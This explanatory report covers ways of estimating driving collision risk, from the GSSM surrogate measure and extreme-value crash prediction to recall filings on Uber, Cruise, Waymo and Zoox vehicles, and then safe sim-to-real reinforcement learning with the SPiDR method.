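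### Scoring a gap by how unusual it is

Time-to-collision also does not account for context, such as a wet road or how closely people usually drive in dense traffic. *Learning collision risk proactively from naturalistic driving data at scale* (Jiao, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Generalised Surrogate Safety Measure (GSSM), which learns this context from ordinary driving, without any examples of crashes.

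GSSM uses a neural network to predict what gaps road users keep in a given context X. The context includes the vehicles' sizes, speeds and directions, and in some versions also the weather, light, road surface and the previous 2.5 seconds of motion. The network outputs a skewed curve called a lognormal distribution. If S is a gap drawn from that distribution and s is the gap actually observed, the danger score is

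$$M=\log_{10}\!\left[\frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln \Pr(S>s\mid X)}\right]$$

The formula is based on how many ordinary gaps one would have to observe before finding one as small as s. The chance that n independent gaps are all larger than s is Pr(S > s | X) raised to the power n. The fraction in the brackets is the n at which this chance falls to one half, and M is the base-10 logarithm of that n.

A median gap scores 0. If a gap is smaller than 99% of those seen in its context, Pr(S > s | X) is 0.99, n is about 69 and the score is about 1.8. If it is smaller than 99.9% of them, n is about 693 and the score is about 2.8.

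Suppose the median gap on a fast road is 20 metres and only 1% of gaps are below 6.3 metres. A gap of 6.3 metres then scores 1.8. In slow traffic with a median gap of 8 metres and the same relative spread, a 6.3-metre gap scores only about 0.3.

The method assumes that within a given context, a smaller gap always means more danger. It also assumes that danger grows as gaps become more unusual, but training does not test this assumption against crashes.

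### The test on 2,591 crashes and near-crashes

Jiao and colleagues tested GSSM on recordings from SHRP2, a study that followed more than 3,300 cars in six US states between 2010 and 2013. The test included 110 crashes and 2,481 near-crashes, in which someone had to brake or swerve sharply to avoid a collision. For comparison, they used 3,777 safe periods from the same recordings. These periods came before the danger began and involved other nearby road users.

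The version of GSSM in the main comparison had learned only from drone recordings of lane changes on German motorways. The comparison tested it in another country, on different kinds of road and with data from different sensors. The older measures in the comparison use fixed formulas. Anticipated collision time divides distance by closing speed, time advantage predicts the time gap between two road users passing the same spot, and the emergency index measures how strongly they must act to avoid each other.

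| Measure | Area under precision-recall curve | Precision when catching 90% of dangers | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSSM | 0.900 | 81% | 2.60 s |
| Emergency index | 0.842 | 54% | 2.26 s |
| Anticipated collision time | 0.824 | 80% | 2.78 s |
| Two-dimensional time-to-collision | 0.818 | 67% | 2.83 s |
| Time advantage | 0.700 | 64% | 1.73 s |

The area under the precision-recall curve is roughly the average share of alarms that are correct as the threshold drops to catch more of the dangerous cases. Perfect scores give 1, and random scores give the share of dangerous cases in the test, here 0.41.

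GSSM had the best ranking overall, so what it learned on German motorways carried over to American roads. It only slightly outperformed anticipated collision time at the 90% setting, and two older measures warned about 0.2 seconds earlier. GSSM gave at least 1.5 seconds of warning for 82% of the dangers it detected. Drivers typically need slightly less time, 1 to 1.3 seconds, to respond.

Jiao and colleagues chose each method's threshold using the same events on which they measured these warning times, picking the one that best balanced missed dangers and false alarms. The test therefore doesn't show whether a threshold chosen beforehand on German data would work on American roads.

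How Jiao and colleagues selected events probably also makes the results look better. SHRP2 does not label which nearby road user was involved in each conflict, so they identified it by a vote among the risk measures. They kept an event only if one candidate received more than a third of the votes, with less than a third against. At least eight of the voting measures were versions of GSSM, and only four were older measures. This step kept 54% of the near-crashes but only 39% of the crashes. If most of the measures missed a danger, the event would usually have been dropped from the test instead of counted as a miss. They also excluded hard braking from the safe periods, which removed some of the harmless situations most likely to cause false alarms.

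### Training data and types of interaction

Jiao and colleagues trained 29 versions of GSSM to see how the training data affected the results. They started with safe driving from SHRP2 itself and added other recordings in growing amounts. Adding German lane changes consistently improved detection of danger during lane changes and merging. Recordings from American city intersections helped at first, but adding more than about a tenth of them made the results worse.

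They suggest that the intersection data pulled the network away from what it had learned from SHRP2, and note that crossing and turning conflicts are only about 14% of the test set. That small share can't explain the decline, because they measured it on crossing, turning and pedestrian events, which the extra data should have helped most. More data on the relevant situations may not help if it comes from a different setting.

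Adding weather, light and road conditions generally improved the results, and adding recent motion improved them further, especially how early the warnings came.

The next table shows results by type of interaction for a version trained on SHRP2's safe driving, with road conditions and recent motion included. The false-positive rates are averages over all thresholds that catch at least 80% of the dangers, and each "best older" figure is the best result among the four older measures.

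| Interaction | Dangerous events | Precision-recall area: GSSM | Precision-recall area: best older | False-positive rate: GSSM | False-positive rate: best older |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 1,787 | 0.858 | 0.911 | 7% | 15% |
| Adjacent lane | 611 | 0.771 | 0.698 | 31% | 47% |
| Crossing or turning | 93 | 0.747 | 0.735 | 40% | 63% |
| Merging | 29 | 0.865 | 0.786 | 21% | 48% |
| Pedestrian, cyclist or animal | 31 | 0.851 | 0.733 | 62% | 91% |

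In rear-end conflicts, which make up more than two thirds of the events, three of the four older measures had a larger area under the precision-recall curve than GSSM. GSSM still gave fewer false alarms at the settings that catch most dangers, and those settings matter more for safety. Its advantage was clearest in conflicts involving sideways movement, where simple formulas work less well.

GSSM's precision-recall area for pedestrians, cyclists and animals was misleading. It was 0.851, almost as high as for rear-end conflicts, yet GSSM flagged an average of 62% of the safe periods as dangerous. Its precision was high because the test contained very few safe periods of that type. Jiao and colleagues suggest that these road users are harder to predict and that the training data included few of them.

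### From near-misses to crash rates

All these results measure how well GSSM ranks short periods taken from recorded events, not the probability of a crash per kilometre. The published figures imply that when GSSM detects 90% of the dangerous periods, it also flags about 14% of the safe ones. If one period in 1,000 were dangerous, as in the earlier base-rate example, about 0.6% of its alarms would be correct instead of 81%.

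The score contains no information about how often crashes happen. If engineers trained a separate version on traffic from each of two towns, about 1% of gaps in each town would score above 1.8, even if one town had ten times as many crashes. Engineers can convert the score into a probability, but only the probability that a gap would be the smallest in a chosen number of observations.

A single junction may take years to produce enough crashes to study, so many road engineers estimate crash rates using extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that estimates rare events from the tail of more common ones. They take either the worst moment in each block of time or every moment beyond a threshold, fit a curve to these near-misses, and extend it to the point of collision.

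Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026), in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, use the threshold method. They put a minus sign in front of each time-to-collision, so that larger values are more dangerous and a collision is at zero. The estimated probability that a near-miss beyond the threshold u reaches zero is

$$R=\left(1+\xi\,\frac{0-u}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

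where σ sets the spread of the tail and ξ sets its shape. The result can depend enormously on ξ. Suppose the threshold is 1.5 seconds, so u is −1.5, and σ is 0.4. If ξ is −0.25, one near-miss in 65,536 becomes a collision. If ξ is −0.20, it is one in 1,024, which is 64 times as many. If ξ is −0.27, collisions are impossible. When Liu and colleagues repeated a one-hour simulation of a single intersection five times, their estimates of ξ ranged from −0.42 to −0.04.

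They compared the method's predictions with police records for five intersections in Leeds, using two sets of simulated near-misses. One set came from vehicles trained on more than 1,000 hours of real driving, and the other from vehicles following simple rules. With the trained vehicles, the average of five hourly estimates fell within the 95% confidence interval for the actual crash rate at all five intersections. With the rule-following vehicles, every prediction was zero or statistically invalid. Earlier researchers had obtained usable predictions from the same rules, but only after adjusting them to vehicle movements at each intersection, which is impossible for an unbuilt intersection.

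The agreement at all five intersections is weaker evidence than it seems. Each intersection had only one to eight recorded crashes in three years, so the confidence intervals are very wide. A guess of 1.2 crashes a year for every intersection would also have fallen within all five intervals. When Liu and colleagues fitted one curve to the near-misses from all five runs together, only three predictions fell within the intervals. At one intersection with one crash a year, the prediction dropped from 1.79 to 0.01. They also scaled their estimates as if morning rush-hour traffic lasted all year.

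The learned vehicles sometimes crashed in the simulator, but their crash rates did not match real ones. At one intersection, the simulation implied 47,304 crashes a year, while police records showed 2.67. At three others, it produced no crashes. Liu and colleagues think the vehicles had learned realistic near-misses but not realistic crashes, because crashes are so rare in driving data.

Other work in this field does not compare its predictions with crashes. In *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR*, Anis, Zhou and Lord (2025) applied extreme value theory to 28 sites along a main road in Miami. They define crash risk as the probability that time-to-collision falls below a critical threshold, so they predict severe near-misses. Their AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.89 measure only how well the predictions rank cases by risk.

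Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Simulating the Unseen* that near-miss measures can rank situations by severity but cannot reliably quantify absolute risk. Many moments with a time-to-collision below 1.5 seconds end safely, and the relation between near-misses and crashes changes with the place, the threshold and the study design. They argue that extreme value theory doesn't solve this, because it depends on assumptions about the tail of the distribution that are hard to check. Anis, Zhou and Lord, who use the method themselves, co-wrote the paper, so some of its users recognise the problem too.

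The method needs no crash records and gives an estimate within hours, which is useful for comparing designs for a new junction, where a good ranking may be enough. But it has too little support so far as a source of crash rates, because the Leeds predictions changed so much with the choice of how to combine the data.

### Learning from ordered comparisons

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment*, train a network only to rank situations by risk, not to estimate calibrated probabilities. They object that GSSM treats unusual situations as dangerous, although an unusual gap can be safe and a common one can be hazardous.

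Their training data consists of pairs in which one moment should be more dangerous than the other. Some pairs take two moments before the same crash or near-crash and treat the later one as more dangerous. Others match a moment from such an event with one from ordinary driving. For the rest, Li, Zhong and colleagues alter a recorded situation to make it worse, for example by shortening the gap or raising the closing speed. If the network gives the two moments scores R₁ and R₂, the modelled probability that moment 1 is more dangerous is

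$$P(1\succ 2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_1-R_2)}}$$

Scores of 2 and 0 give the same probability, 88%, as scores of 12 and 10. Training on pairs therefore teaches the network which scores should be higher, but not their absolute level. To anchor the scale, Li, Zhong and colleagues assign moments of impact a fixed high score, but the scores are still not crash probabilities.

The network was trained on 180 dangerous and 129 safe sequences from the 100-Car study, which recorded about 2 million miles of American driving. It was then tested on crashes from SHRP2. The table gives the average false-positive rate over thresholds that catch at least 90% of the dangers.

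| Score | 100-Car | SHRP2 crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on comparisons | 3% | 14% |
| GSSM | 17% | 24% |
| Two-dimensional time-to-collision | 20% | 48% |
| Emergency index | 16% | 55% |
| Time advantage | 16% | 56% |

The new network still performed best on SHRP2, but its false-positive rate rose almost fivefold. Some of this increase is probably because the test was harder, since the three fixed formulas, which had no training data to overfit, also did much worse on SHRP2. The SHRP2 test contained only crashes, whereas the 100-Car test also included near-crashes.

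The network's average warning time on SHRP2 was 5.96 seconds, compared with 2.63 seconds for GSSM. The network's figure calls for caution because warning time is measured from the first alarm in a recording, even if the score later falls back below the threshold. The network was also trained to score every moment of a dangerous recording above ordinary driving, so it may detect a generally risky situation long before a collision begins to develop.

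Li, Zhong and colleagues also trained a network on simulated conflicts alone. It did little better than chance on real recordings, with an average false-positive rate of about 80% on the same measure. The simulated cars followed a simple driving rule that Liu and colleagues had tried in Leeds, where it gave no usable predictions. Simulated conflicts did help when real data was scarce, cutting the false-positive rate from 29% to about 17%, but they made almost no difference once there were more real recordings.

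## Misjudged hazards in driverless fleets

Accident investigations and recall filings cover what happens when a car acts on a wrong estimate, which tests on recorded crashes leave out. Investigators can reconstruct a crash from the car's logs to within a fraction of a second. A recall filing is shorter, and the company writes it to notify the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, of a defect. For a driverless fleet, a recall usually means a software update that the company installs on its own cars.

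These documents start from something that went wrong, so they can show which errors got past a company's tests, but not how well an estimate ranks danger overall or how often its numbers are right. Companies rarely disclose whether the faulty component was learned. In all six filings discussed below, Waymo either entered "NR" (not reported) in the recall form's field for the cause of the defect or left it blank.

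### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an SUV running Uber's experimental driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. The car was travelling at about 45 mph. The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency, published the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

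The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a typical goal for its class, such as a vehicle following its lane. Whenever the software changed an object's class, it discarded the earlier positions. Unknown objects had no goal, so the software treated them as standing still.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
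| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

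She was walking towards the car's lane throughout these seconds. The sensors detected her in good time, but the software discarded the evidence of her sideways movement each time it relabelled her. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Even that label might not have been enough, because the software did not assign a crossing goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk either. It could predict their crossing only from their observed movement, and only while it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

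The delay mattered because Uber had limited the software's braking to 7 m/s² and the rate of increase in braking to 5 m/s³. Under those limits, a car travelling at 45 mph needs about 42 metres to stop, which it would cover in roughly 2.1 seconds without braking. A correct prediction 2.5 seconds before impact would have left just enough room to stop, but it came only 1.2 seconds before.

For the next second the software held off braking. Uber had added this pause because it feared that false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. The pause was meant to give the software time to check the hazard, or the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert her when the pause began. She was looking down towards her phone and looked up about a second before impact. When the pause ended, the braking the software was allowed to use could no longer prevent a collision. It therefore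 sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown, and the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety procedures as a contributing factor. It reported that the classifier combined camera, radar and lidar (laser) data, but not whether the classifier was learned. The discarded history and the one-second pause were design choices that made an unstable label fatal.

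Uber could have found the problem sooner. Its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers. Uber also trained its operators on a closed course with motorised pedestrian dummies. It could easily have tested the software by sending the same dummies across the road in front of a car it was driving.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when reclassifying it, to treat crossing mid-block as a possible goal for pedestrians, and to brake immediately even when a collision is unavoidable. When Uber simulated the crash with the new software, the car recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Volvo, which built the SUV, simulated the crash with its own emergency braking system, which Uber had switched off during automated driving. That system avoided the collision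 in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

Neither simulation is strong evidence, because Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly and Uber's engineers already knew which crash they had to prevent. Uber also reported that removing the pause had not increased false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

### Cruise's misread collision

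On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The engineering firm Exponent analysed the car's data, and Cruise (2024) released a redacted version of Exponent's findings along with a law firm's investigation.

The pedestrian landed in the car's lane 0.78 seconds before the car hit her, the last moment at which braking could have prevented contact. The car began braking 0.25 seconds before impact and hit her at 18.6 mph. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. The software had compared the car's path with the predicted paths of the pedestrian and the Nissan but had not checked whether the Nissan might hit the pedestrian.

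The more serious error came after the impact. The car stopped within two seconds, then drove forward about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph, with the pedestrian underneath. The software had misclassified the impact as a side collision, so the car pulled over when it should have made an emergency stop.

Exponent traced the mistake to an inaccurate record of where the pedestrian was. One camera still showed her legs, and the software briefly detected them, but it neither classified nor tracked them, and it never identified that someone was under the car. A map error made things worse. The car was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but the map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not treat it as a place to stop. The car finally stopped when one rear wheel turned differently from the others and triggered a fault response.

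Unlike in Tempe, changing labels did not contribute, because the software responded the same way to a collision with any non-vehicle. Exponent did not specify in its published conclusions whether the component that judged the collision type was learned.

People discovered the dragging before any automatic check detected it. A contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood, and at 3:45 the next morning an engineer who had examined the car's data told colleagues what had happened. Cruise's communications staff had already drafted a statement for reporters claiming the car stopped immediately after impact.

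Cruise spent about three weeks reviewing past driving data and running simulations to see whether the error could happen again. Its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed that November, estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could occur every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and wrote an update that would have kept the car still. The company also dismissed many of its leaders and cut 24% of its workforce, according to Koopman's (2024) safety analysis of the crash.

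A related weakness appeared at Zoox 19 months later, in May 2025, when an e-scooter rider in San Francisco hit one of its stopped robotaxis and fell beside it. The car then started to move but did not touch the rider. According to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), its cars, when stopped or nearly stopped, could lose track of a person lying right next to them. Zoox updated its software within two weeks.

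### Predicting how other vehicles will move

Other recalls involved vehicles that moved in ways the software didn't predict. In March 2023, a Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. The car had detected both sections of the bus before the rear section blocked its view of the front one. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software predicted the hidden front section would keep moving forward and pull the rear along. But the bus was slowing down, and the car braked too late.

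In December 2023, a tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards through Phoenix, with the pickup at an angle and sticking out into the next lane. A Waymo car hit the pickup, the tow truck carried on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit it too. Nobody was hurt. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) attributes the danger to an incorrect prediction of the towed vehicle's motion, but it doesn't disclose what motion the software predicted or whether the predictor was learned.

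The second collision shows how errors repeat across a fleet. If one human driver misjudges an oddly towed truck, we learn little about the next driver. But cars running the same software are likely to make the same mistake in the same situation, so one wrong estimate can cause several crashes before anyone can correct it.

In April 2025, a Zoox robotaxi collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) describes an error in how its software predicted the movement of cars that creep out of a driveway and then stop. When the robotaxi was traveling above 40 mph, the software could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that such a car would continue into the robotaxi's lane, and plan a path that left too little time to react if the car stopped instead.

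This is the closest any of the companies comes to describing a calibration failure. A less confident prediction could have led to a plan that was safe whether or not the other car stopped. But even a well-calibrated system can make a confident mistake, and Zoox did not publish the probabilities, so we can't tell whether its predictions were overconfident in general or only in this situation.

### Hazards the cars detected but underrated

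A car can detect an object correctly and still misjudge how much harm it would do. In May 2024, an empty Waymo car was pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley when it hit a wooden utility pole. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions for such a collision:

- The pole stood within the road's boundaries, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the drivable surface.
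- The perception system gave the pole a low damage score.
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- There was nothing else near the pole that the car would have avoided.

The damage score presumably estimates how much harm hitting an object would do, which makes this the clearest example of a faulty danger estimate in the recall filings. The list also suggests that the fault could stay hidden where the map included a hard edge, because cars would keep away from a pole there whatever its score. The recalled software and maps went back to March 2022, so the scores may have been wrong for two years without causing a collision. Waymo corrected the software's response to poles and added the missing map edges.

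Waymo did not publish scores for the pole or any harmless objects, or explain how the software calculates them. This leaves it unclear whether the software ranked poles below harmless objects or only scored everything too low.

Collisions with chains and gates were more common. NHTSA cited seven between December 2022 and April 2024, and Waymo reported nine more, none of which caused injuries. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) attributes the collisions to how the software either detected the barrier or responded to it, but does not specify which applied in each case. These collisions are weak evidence about danger estimates because the system may have failed to detect a barrier rather than misjudged its danger.

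A Waymo car that entered a flooded road in April 2026 raises the same question. The car detected water that might be impassable, but it only slowed down and carried on. The software may have underestimated the danger, or estimated it correctly and responded too weakly. When Waymo filed its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) in May, it had not yet developed a final remedy, but it had restricted where and when its cars could drive, to keep them away from fast roads likely to flood.

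Waymo's largest group of errors in 2026 involved motorway construction zones. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted motorway driving until it had introduced measures to improve how its cars recognised and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into lanes with active construction.

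Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible reasons, which may both apply: the software wrongly prioritised other motorway hazards, or it did not recognise the construction zone. The first would be a ranking error. The update improves recognition, gives construction zones higher priority and slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo's first measures evidently did not cover the situation in May, which suggests that they dealt with particular closures rather than the underlying error.

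### False alarms and a faulty update

Overestimating danger can also cause crashes. In April 2024, motorcycles hit two Zoox test cars from behind after the cars braked unnecessarily hard. One car braked for a cyclist alongside it, and the other braked because its software, according to Zoox, "incorrectly anticipated a collision". A driving simulator that counted only collisions ahead of the car would have recorded both stops as harmless.

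Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* likewise describes cars that could brake unexpectedly for a wrongly perceived risk ahead while someone was following closely. These cases help explain why Uber introduced its pause. Uber's mistake was to suppress braking in real emergencies as well as false ones, without a reliable substitute.

A software update can also make a danger estimate wrong, even if road conditions stay the same, by changing a component around it. Waymo's software has long moved cars out of the way of priority vehicles such as buses. In August 2025, Waymo released a new version that predicted other road users' intentions differently. When some cars had stopped for a school bus with flashing lights, the software then classified them as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and they drove on while children might have been crossing. Waymo knows of 12 traffic citations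 but no collisions.

The buses, the rules and the feature for making way had not changed. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes the behaviour to the new predictions, which the feature used as inputs. The update therefore created a distribution shift for the feature. A test of the predictor alone might have shown an improvement. Replaying old encounters with stopped school buses through the whole system would have been a better test.

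### How the companies found the errors

The table shows how long each error persisted after the first known event. Companies sometimes took cars off the road or restricted their routes in the meantime.

| Error | First known event | What revealed it | Update on all affected cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, articulated bus | 23 March 2023 | Collision | 2 days later |
| Waymo, towed pickup | 11 December 2023 | Two collisions | 32 days later |
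| Waymo, utility pole | 21 May 2024 | Collision | 16 days later |
| Waymo, chains and gates | 4 December 2022 | Repeated collisions | About 25 months later |
| Zoox, car leaving a driveway | 8 April 2025 | Collision | 9 days later |
| Waymo, school buses | 22 September 2025 | Monitoring of the fleet | 56 days later |
| Waymo, construction zones | 11 April 2026 | Cars entering closed roads | 79 days later |

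The school-bus error stands out because Waymo found it without a collision. Its engineers noticed that cars were passing stopped school buses more often and traced the increase to the August release. They could notice it because passing a stopped school bus is a visible mistake even when nobody gets hurt, whereas an error in a damage score stays hidden until the car hits something.

Recall filings don't show how often testing before release works, because a company doesn't have to recall software that it corrected before putting it on the road. They do show that simulation can often reproduce an error once engineers know what to look for. Zoox took two days to establish, with simulation and other analysis, that its driveway error occurred only above 40 mph. The company probably missed the error earlier more because of the scenarios it chose to test than because its simulator was unrealistic.

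A crash alone does not prove that an estimate was wrong, either. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo reported minor injuries, and NHTSA opened an investigation. The software may have underestimated the risk of driving past parked cars at school drop-off time, or it may have had no chance to avoid a hidden child. To determine which, investigators would need the car's estimates from the seconds before impact, as they had in Tempe.

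### Good crash rates and wrong estimates

None of these errors shows that driverless cars crash more often than human drivers do. A fleet can have a much lower crash rate than human drivers and still misjudge a rare kind of object almost every time. Its total crash rate is a sum over all the kinds of situation it meets:

$$\text{crashes per million miles}=\sum_k \lambda_k\,q_k$$

where λ_k is how often situation k comes up per million miles and q_k is the chance that it ends in a crash.

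Suppose human drivers have three injury crashes per million miles and a driverless fleet has one. Suppose also that the fleet encounters an awkwardly towed truck once every 10 million miles and hits it every time. Those collisions account for 0.1 of the fleet's one crash per million miles. Eliminating them would only move the fleet's crash rate from 67% below the human rate to 70% below. The overall rate is low because the fleet handles common situations well, and it is almost no help in detecting the error with the truck.

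Uber's record before the Tempe crash gave little warning for a similar reason. According to the NTSB, Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves over about 18 months. Another vehicle hit the test car in 33 of them. The test car hit something in only two, and neither involved a pedestrian. Someone judging the software by that record would have worried about rear-end collisions rather than how it tracked people crossing the road.

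A fleet may also not have driven far enough for a rare error to appear. The dragging in San Francisco was the first pedestrian injury involving a Cruise car in more than five million miles. Cruise later estimated that such a collision happens once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If that is right, five million miles had only a 5% to 39% chance of including one, so a clean record was more likely than not even with the fault in every car.

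Comparisons with human drivers are more informative when they cover the same situation. Before recalling its school-bus software, Waymo looked at how often human drivers illegally pass stopped school buses. Exponent's analysis of the Cruise crash went further and compared each stage with what a human driver would probably have done. An attentive driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too, but would have noticed the impact and checked before driving on. In a fleet-wide crash rate, both stages count as one collision.

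## Cost limits learned in simulation and tested outside it

The driverless cars used danger estimates to decide how to react in the moment, whereas engineers using constrained reinforcement learning apply them earlier, to train the behaviour itself. A program tries out actions, usually in a simulator where crashes do no damage, and searches for the behaviour that earns the most reward while keeping its estimated harm below a cost limit. If the estimate is too low for the real robot, the robot can exceed a limit it met in training.

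### Reward under a cost limit

A policy is a rule that chooses an action for each state, for example how hard to accelerate given a car's position and speed. At each step t, the robot collects a reward r_t for progress and a cost c_t for harm. A discount factor γ, often 0.99, makes each later step count slightly less. For a policy π, the expected totals and the training problem are

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t r_t\Bigr],\qquad C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t c_t\Bigr],\qquad \max_\pi J(\pi)\ \text{ subject to }\ C(\pi)\le d$$

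where d is the cost limit. Suppose a robot pays a cost of 1 for every step on which it moves too fast. If it always speeds, its total is 100, so a limit of 5 lets it speed on about 5% of steps. The limit applies to the average over many runs. A policy that speeds constantly in one run out of 20 and never in the others also meets it.

Nobody knows the true average cost during training, so engineers train a neural network, the cost critic, to predict the total future cost of taking an action in a given state. One common method compares the critic's average prediction with the limit d before each update. If the prediction is above d, the update lowers the cost, and otherwise it raises the reward. When bolder behaviour earns more reward, training tends to end just below the limit, which leaves little room for error.

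### From a small error to a broken limit

*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) proves that a policy can break its cost limit in reality however closely the simulator matches reality. In the paper's example, a robot chooses once between two actions. Either action can lead to a zone where the robot receives one point of reward and one point of cost on every later step, or to a zone where it receives neither. The table shows the example with a simulator whose probabilities are off by ten percentage points, a discount factor γ of 0.99 and a cost limit of 59.4.

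| Action | Chance of reaching the costly zone: simulator | Chance: reality | Total cost: simulator | Total cost: reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 60% | 70% | 59.4 | 69.3 |
| Cautious | 50% | 60% | 49.5 | 59.4 |

In the simulator, the bold action barely meets the limit and earns the most reward, so training selects it. In reality, it exceeds the limit by 17%, while the cautious action would have met it. The simulator ranks the two actions correctly, but that isn't enough to keep the system within the limit, because the limit is an absolute number. This is a case of concept shift, because the same action in the same state leads to harm more often in reality than in the simulator.

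As and colleagues also derive a bound on the real cost:

$$C_{\text{real}}(\pi)\le C_{\text{sim}}(\pi)+\frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[W(s,a)\bigr]$$

Here W(s,a) measures the simulator's error in predicting what follows action a in state s. It is the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance you would have to move the predicted next states to match the real ones. L is the most that total future cost can change per unit of change in the state. The average covers the states and actions that the policy meets in the simulator, with later steps discounted.

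In the example, the two zones are one unit apart, so W is 0.1 on the first step and zero afterwards. The first step has a weight of 0.01 in the average, and L is 100, so the bound allows an extra cost of 99 × 100 × 0.001 = 9.9, which equals the gap in the table.

A simulator's average error depends on which situations the policy encounters, so a simulator that is accurate for ordinary driving can still be inaccurate for the policy that training selects. That policy may spend much of its time in situations where the simulator is least accurate.

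### The error that optimisation adds

Choosing the action that looks safest adds an error of its own, even when the estimates are right on average. Suppose a robot can choose among 100 actions, each with a true collision risk of 5%. The estimates of these risks have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The lowest of 100 such errors is typically about 2.5 standard deviations below zero, so the lowest estimate averages

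$$5\%-2.5\times 2\%=0\%$$

The chosen action's estimated risk is close to zero, but it ends in a collision one time in 20. With only 10 actions, the lowest estimate would average about 1.9%. Searching more actions lowers the estimated risk of the chosen action but doesn't change its actual risk.

A cost limit doesn't prevent this. If the limit is a 1% risk, each action has only a 2.3% chance of getting an estimate low enough to pass, but the chance that at least one of the 100 passes is about 90%.

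Engineers can correct random errors by re-estimating the chosen action's risk with fresh data, which gives 5% on average. But simulators also have systematic errors. If the simulated tyres grip too well on a wet corner, every new run repeats the error, and a policy that maximises reward will tend to take that corner too fast. *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (2026) proves that the best policy in a simulator can be unusable in reality. In its five-state example, the shortest simulated path to the goal passes through a state from which the real system can't recover.

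### Adding simulator disagreement to the cost

Many engineers use domain randomisation, which trains a policy in many simulators that vary properties such as mass, friction and motor strength. This makes the policy less dependent on any one simulator's mistakes. However, the limit then applies to the average cost across the simulators, and the cost in the real world may be higher. Earlier methods for safe transfer trained the policy against the worst plausible simulator, refined it in a more accurate one, or used real trials to choose among policies trained in simulation.

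SPiDR, short for Sim-to-real via Pessimistic Domain Randomization, raises the cost wherever the randomised simulators disagree. At each training step, it gives the same state and action to n simulators and compares the next states they predict, s₁ to sₙ. The cost that counts towards the limit becomes

$$\tilde c(s,a)=c(s,a)+\lambda\,v(s,a),\qquad v(s,a)=\sum_j \mathrm{Var}(s_{1,j},\dots,s_{n,j})$$

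where j runs over the components of the state, such as position and speed, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The idea resembles the dropout variance on the Donkey Car, except that the disagreement is between simulators instead of versions of one network. If half the simulators predict that a turn will tip the robot over and half predict that it won't, the turn becomes expensive even if its average cost is acceptable. Eight simulators were enough in tests on three simulated tasks, and they added little to the training time.

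If the penalty is always at least as large as the simulator's error, scaled as in the bound, the real cost can't exceed d. However, disagreement between simulators is only a proxy for error. They may all agree and be wrong, for example because none of them models how tyres slip. The analysis by As and colleagues includes a separate term for this mismatch, which more simulated data can't reduce.

SPiDR was tested on a remote-controlled race car and a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. The car had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or leaving its arena, and harder impacts counted as a higher cost. The Go1 had to follow movement commands while keeping its joints out of the outermost quarter of their range, because excessive joint motion can make its legs collide. Each car policy was given five trials, and each Go1 policy ten.

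Without the penalty, policies that met the limit in simulation exceeded it by a wide margin on both robots. With the penalty, both robots stayed within the limit. As and colleagues got the same result on the Go1 with a second training algorithm. Five or ten trials is a small sample for estimating an average cost, but the difference was large.

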